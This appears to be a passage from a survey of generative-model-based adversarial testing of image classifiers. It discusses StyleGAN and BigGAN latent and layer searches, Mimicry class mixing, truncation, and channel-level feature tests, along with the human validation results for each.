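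On the harder datasets, the GAN's images were already flawed before the search. If its starting images had been as good as real ones, the classifier should have recognised them about as often. On MNIST it recognised 99 of 100, matching its accuracy on real images, but it recognised only 84 on SVHN and 69 on CIFAR-10, which is 11 and 17 points below its accuracy on those datasets. It recognised the diffusion model's starting images as often as real ones on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. This check is rough, because a classifier can recognise an image that people would find unconvincing.

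The search then started only from images that the classifier had recognised, but people still rejected most of the final images. The search may have damaged good images, or people might have rejected many of them even before the search. We can't tell from the counts, because the assessors labelled only the final images. Riccio and Tonella's two BigGAN results show that the search can badly damage ImageNet images, but they did not test CIFAR-10.

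Ambiguous labels seem to matter more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark, at most 23% of the fooling SVHN images from any of the three generators kept their label, at either step. On CIFAR-10, 43% of the diffusion model's fooling images did, with the same classifier and the same rule for assessors. If people saw both sets of images at the same size, ambiguity alone can't explain why only 7% of the GAN's images kept their label. Song and colleagues may still be right to worry about ambiguous CIFAR-10 labels, but their check on real images covered only MNIST.

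Missing variety is the hardest cause to detect in these results. If a generator never learned to produce some kinds of dog, the search has fewer recognizable dogs to try and may end with a bad picture or another animal. Assessors would then record an invalid image or a wrong class, which wouldn't reveal that missing variety was the reason. The AC-GAN results on ImageNet show that a generator can lack both variety and quality, but nobody has measured how much either contributes to failed searches.

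A survey that mixed real CIFAR-10 photographs, GAN images made without the search and GAN images found by it would separate most of these causes. *GIFTbench* (Riccio, 2026) offers a tool that runs genetic searches over autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models, which would make the survey images easier to produce.

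## What is gained by searching the generator's inner layers?

The main gain is control over which features of the image change. Moving the latent code $z$ can alter an object's shape, texture and colour together, while a search of the inner layers can alter one of them and leave the others mostly unchanged. When people checked the resulting images, those with small changes of this kind usually still showed the intended class, but images made by mixing the inner codes of two different classes did so much less often.

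### How StyleGAN feeds its code to every layer

An ordinary generator receives $z$ only at its first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, in which a mapping network of eight layers first turns $z$, a list of 512 numbers, into an intermediate code $w$ of the same length. A second network then draws the image in 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4 by 4 up to 1,024 by 1,024, and every one of these layers receives $w$.

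Inside a layer, the unfinished image is a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where certain patterns occur. The layer uses $w$ to calculate a scale $\gamma_i$ and a shift $\beta_i$ for each map $x_i$. These numbers are called the style, and the layer applies them as follows:

$$\gamma_i\, \frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + \beta_i,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the map's mean and standard deviation. Take a value of 14 in a map with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. It is two standard deviations above the mean, so a scale of 3 and a shift of 1 turn it into 7. If an earlier layer had doubled the whole map, the value would be 28, the mean 20 and the standard deviation 4, and the result would still be 7. Each style therefore has its effect mainly in one layer, before the next style replaces it.

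Karras and colleagues showed what different layers control by giving some layers the code of one face and the rest the code of another. The layers up to a resolution of 8 by 8 carried over pose, face shape and eyeglasses. The next layers, up to 32 by 32, carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers mainly set the colours. Each layer also receives random noise, which determines details such as where individual hairs fall.

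The mapping network also makes the latent code easier to control. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Since $z$ must follow a normal distribution, the generator has to bend its latent space so that no likely $z$ produces one, and moving in a straight line through $z$ may then change hair length and sex together. The distribution of $w$ is not fixed in advance, so the mapping network can undo much of this bending.

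### Small changes to styles and noise

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, attacked classifiers through StyleGAN's styles and noise. In the first version of this work, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, they objected to Song and colleagues' search because a small move in $z$ can change an image greatly or make it unrealistic. Write $s$ for all the style numbers, $\eta$ for the noise and $J$ for the classifier's loss on a wrong class $t$. Each step of their attack is

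$$s \leftarrow s - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J(f(g(s,\eta)), t)), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta - \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\eta J(f(g(s,\eta)), t)).$$

This repeats the fast gradient sign step but applies it to the generator's inner values instead of to pixels. The attack can change the styles, the noise or both. In an untargeted attack, $t$ is the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

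The attack changes the style numbers only slightly. For LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, $\epsilon$ was 0.004 in the untargeted attack, so ten steps changed no style number by more than 0.04. On average, about four to nine steps were enough to fool the classifier. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on LSUN, high-resolution CelebA faces and CIFAR-10.

Three workers labelled each of 4,800 LSUN images. The majority label was correct for 98.7% of the images with changed styles and 99.7% of those with changed noise, compared with 84% to 91% for Song and colleagues' images. Short moves probably explain part of the improvement, but the generators may also have helped. Poursaeed and colleagues give the example of a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms. If each LSUN class had its own generator, the search could hardly have turned a bedroom into a kitchen. Stutz and colleagues used a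 separate generator for each class of digit as the same safeguard. Nobody labelled the CIFAR-10 images, so there is no similar evidence that they kept their class.

They also argue that coarse changes of style, such as gender, do not alter the label. Whether that is true depends on the task. In the faces that Karras and colleagues made by mixing styles, the coarse layers controlled eyeglasses, so changing those layers could alter the correct label for a classifier that detects glasses.

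Training on the new images raised accuracy on unaltered LSUN photographs slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5%. Training on Song and colleagues' images lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues think that requiring the target and auxiliary classifiers to disagree harms image quality. That requirement can't explain the drop in MNIST accuracy if they kept the original settings, which gave the auxiliary classifier zero weight. Wrong labels are another possible cause, since some of Song and colleagues' digits did not show the intended class.

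### Changes inside BigGAN

A generator doesn't need StyleGAN's design for a search to reach its inner layers. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn and colleagues added a perturbation $p_i$ to the output of each layer of BigGAN:

$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + \sigma_i \odot p_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of values that layer $i$ passes on, $\sigma_i$ holds the standard deviation of each value, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of 1 in $p_i$ therefore shifts a value by one standard deviation, whatever its normal range. The search starts by limiting the total length of the perturbation to 1, then relaxes the limit slightly after every step until the classifier gives a wrong class chosen in advance. For example, to make a classifier label a picture of a volcano as a goldfish, the search darkened the sky, added lava and adjusted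 the texture of the trees.

The table gives the average length needed to fool four ImageNet classifiers. A larger number means that the classifier was harder to fool.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, trained on $L_2$ pixel attacks | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
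| ResNet-50, trained on $L_\infty$ pixel attacks | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Training the classifiers on pixel attacks made them harder to fool through the last layers, which affect fine texture, but much easier to fool through the first layers, which affect shape and background. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a classifier to ignore fine texture, so it relies more on coarse features that may also be misleading. Some of the lengths are too high. Fooling EfficientNet took a length of 36 when the search could change every layer but only 22 when it could change just the middle ones, so the wider search must have missed shorter solutions.

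Five judges first removed the images in which BigGAN had failed to show the intended class. When the search could change every layer, it fooled each classifier on over 80% of the remaining images while people still saw the same class. This test was lenient because only the judges who had accepted the original voted on the altered version, and they saw the two side by side.

Riccio and Tonella's comparison of two BigGAN tools also supports searching the inner layers. The tool that changed inner layers kept the intended class far more often than the one that added noise to latent codes.

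### Mixing two classes

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a tool called Mimicry that blends the StyleGAN codes of two classes. It needs only the classifier's confidences. Latent-HSJA also moves from one StyleGAN code towards another, but Mimicry can blend each layer $\ell$ by a different amount:

$$w'_\ell = \kappa_\ell\, w_{0,\ell} + (1 - \kappa_\ell)\, w_{1,\ell}.$$

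The code $w_0$ belongs to the starting image, and $w_1$ to an image of the class the classifier ranks second. Suppose the starting image shows a blue car and the other a white truck. Lowering $\kappa_\ell$ in the last layers should mostly change the car's colour, while lowering it in the first layers gives the car more of the truck's shape.

An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights, with a budget of 15,000 classifier predictions per result. Its main objective is to minimise

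$$\frac{|p_0 - p_1|}{p_0 + p_1},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the classifier's confidences in the two classes. Mimicry therefore looks for a tie, and the classifier's final answer may be right or wrong.

As with Zhao and colleagues' search, a changed answer is not in itself a mistake, and neither is a tie. What matters is where people change their own answer. Suppose a search mixes a 5 with a 6, and people start to see a 6 when the mixture is 50% 6:

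- If the classifier switches at 35%, the image at that point still looks like a 5, so the new answer is wrong.
- If it switches at 50%, the image lies between the two digits and uncertainty is reasonable.
- If it switches at 60%, the new answer is right. The mistakes are the images between 50% and 60%, which the classifier still labels 5.

Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on five datasets, including the first ten classes of ImageNet. For each dataset, about 20 people looked at ten of its images and marked every class they recognised. The table gives the results as percentages of judgments. The last two columns come from the paper's totals, which treat each judgment as naming at most one class.

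| Dataset | Original class | Class mixed in | Some other class | No class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 | 42 | 8 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42 | 28 | 25 | 6 |
| SVHN | 24 | 33 | 30 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47 | 9 | 24 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 19 | 6 | 46 | 29 |

On MNIST, people's answers were split between two classes almost as evenly as the classifier's output. We would expect this if each digit lay between the two classes, but the averages would look the same if half of the digits were clear examples of one class and half of the other. In that case, the classifier's uncertainty would have been a mistake.

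The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence of classifier weakness. The classifier was nearly tied between the original class and the one mixed in, but people saw the original about five times as often. StyleGAN2, the improved version that Mimicry used for CIFAR-10, probably helped too. If two people judged each image independently, both would see the original class in at least 22% of images on average, compared with 7% for the small GAN in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. Mimicry's search also had a different goal, so the generator may not explain the whole difference.

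Most of the ImageNet images failed. The classifier still ranked the original class among its top two for 93% of Mimicry's images, but only a quarter of people's judgments named either of the two classes. The search had found images that the classifier scored as ties between the two classes, but that mostly looked to people like something else or like nothing in particular.

### Moving codes towards the average

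Truncation makes generated images more typical by moving each code towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w}).$$

With $\psi = 1$ the codes don't change, and with $\psi = 0$ every code becomes the average. Suppose one coordinate has an average of 0.2, and its values in two codes are 1.2 and −0.8. At $\psi = 0.6$ they become 0.8 and −0.4. The distance between them shrinks from 2.0 to 1.2, so the images become more typical and less varied. StyleGAN can also truncate only the coarse layers and leave fine detail unchanged.

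Merabishvili and colleagues tested whether truncation helps their mixing search, which builds on Mimicry and looks for the smallest share of the second class that changes the classifier's prediction. For each setting, they collected 25 pairs of starting and final images. Two annotators saw each final image with its original class name and judged whether it was a valid example of that class, settling disagreements by discussion.

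| Truncation | MNIST accepted | MNIST variety | CIFAR-10 accepted | CIFAR-10 variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| $\psi = 0.8$ | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| $\psi = 0.7$ | 56% | 0.190 | 60% | 0.406 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| $\psi = 0.5$ | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

Variety is the average LPIPS distance between accepted images. With truncation at $\psi = 0.6$, it was about 22% lower on MNIST and 10% lower on CIFAR-10 than with no truncation. On Fashion-MNIST, the annotators accepted 92% of the images even without truncation, so the acceptance rate had little room to improve.

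The samples are too small to establish the best setting. On MNIST, the number of accepted images rose from 11 to 20 out of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$. A rise that large would be unusual by chance, but $\psi = 0.6$ was also the best of several settings, which makes a chance result more likely. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance. Telling the annotators which class to look for also made the test easier than asking them to name what they saw. Even so, they rejected more than half of the untruncated MNIST images. In most of those cases, the mixture was no longer a good example of its original class by the time the classifier's prediction changed.

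Truncation also made the search more efficient on CIFAR-10. Without it, the search used 275 starting codes to find 13 accepted images, or about 21 per image. At $\psi = 0.6$, it needed about nine per image.

A second method mixed no classes and only lowered $\psi$ until the classifier's answer changed. The annotators accepted 19 of its 25 images on MNIST, all 25 on Fashion-MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. These results are close to the best ones from mixing, so mixing in a second class doesn't seem necessary for finding mistakes.

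### Changing one channel at a time

Changing the code $w$ can still alter several features at once. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found in *StyleSpace Analysis* that the individual style numbers, called channels, separate visible features better than $w$ does. Many of these channels each control a single feature in one part of the image.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, used these channels in a tool called Detect. For a classifier that detects glasses, it works as follows:

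1. Generate a face and use the classifier's gradient to rank the channels by their effect on its score.
2. Keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top five in each fine layer.
3. Change each of these channels on its own, in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence, and keep those that lower the score by more than 40%.
4. Show a vision-language model the two faces and a map of their differences, and ask whether the glasses changed.
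5. If they did not, count the channel as spurious, meaning that it affects the classifier but should not. If they did, find the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer and have the model label the new image.

The fourth step addresses the problem with mixing. A face whose eyebrows have changed still has glasses, so a classifier that stops detecting the glasses has made a mistake. Chen and colleagues compared several vision-language models with human annotators and found generally high agreement, although judging which feature had changed was harder than labelling the final image.

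Two classifiers were both more than 99% accurate at detecting glasses, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that they differed in which changes influenced them. For a ResNet-50, 329 of 415 influential changes involved the glasses. For a vision transformer with a frozen backbone, only 55 of 168 did, and the rest involved features such as lighting or the width of the face.

However, the channels were not as cleanly separated as the method assumes. The paper counts 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels for the transformer, but only 60 in total, so at least 35 must be in both groups. These channels apparently changed the glasses in some faces but not in others.

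Chen and colleagues also compared Mimicry with a simpler version of Detect that had no relevance check, using faces, dog breeds and cars. On the glasses task, Detect's images stayed much closer to their starting images, with a structural similarity of 0.73 against 0.42 for Mimicry. Detect took 1.3 seconds per image and Mimicry took 97. Detect's time seems to exclude ranking the channels, which took about 5.8 seconds in a separate test. Much of the speed also comes from white-box access, since ranking the channels without gradients took 140 seconds. For dog breeds, the researchers considered general vision-language models too unreliable for deciding which features matter, so that test did not check whether a changed dog still belonged to its original breed.

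Recent work also optimises the latent codes of diffusion systems. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) adjusts the code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, with a soft limit of 16/255 on each pixel change. Its images optimised to fool a ResNet-50 fooled nine ImageNet classifiers, including the ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average.
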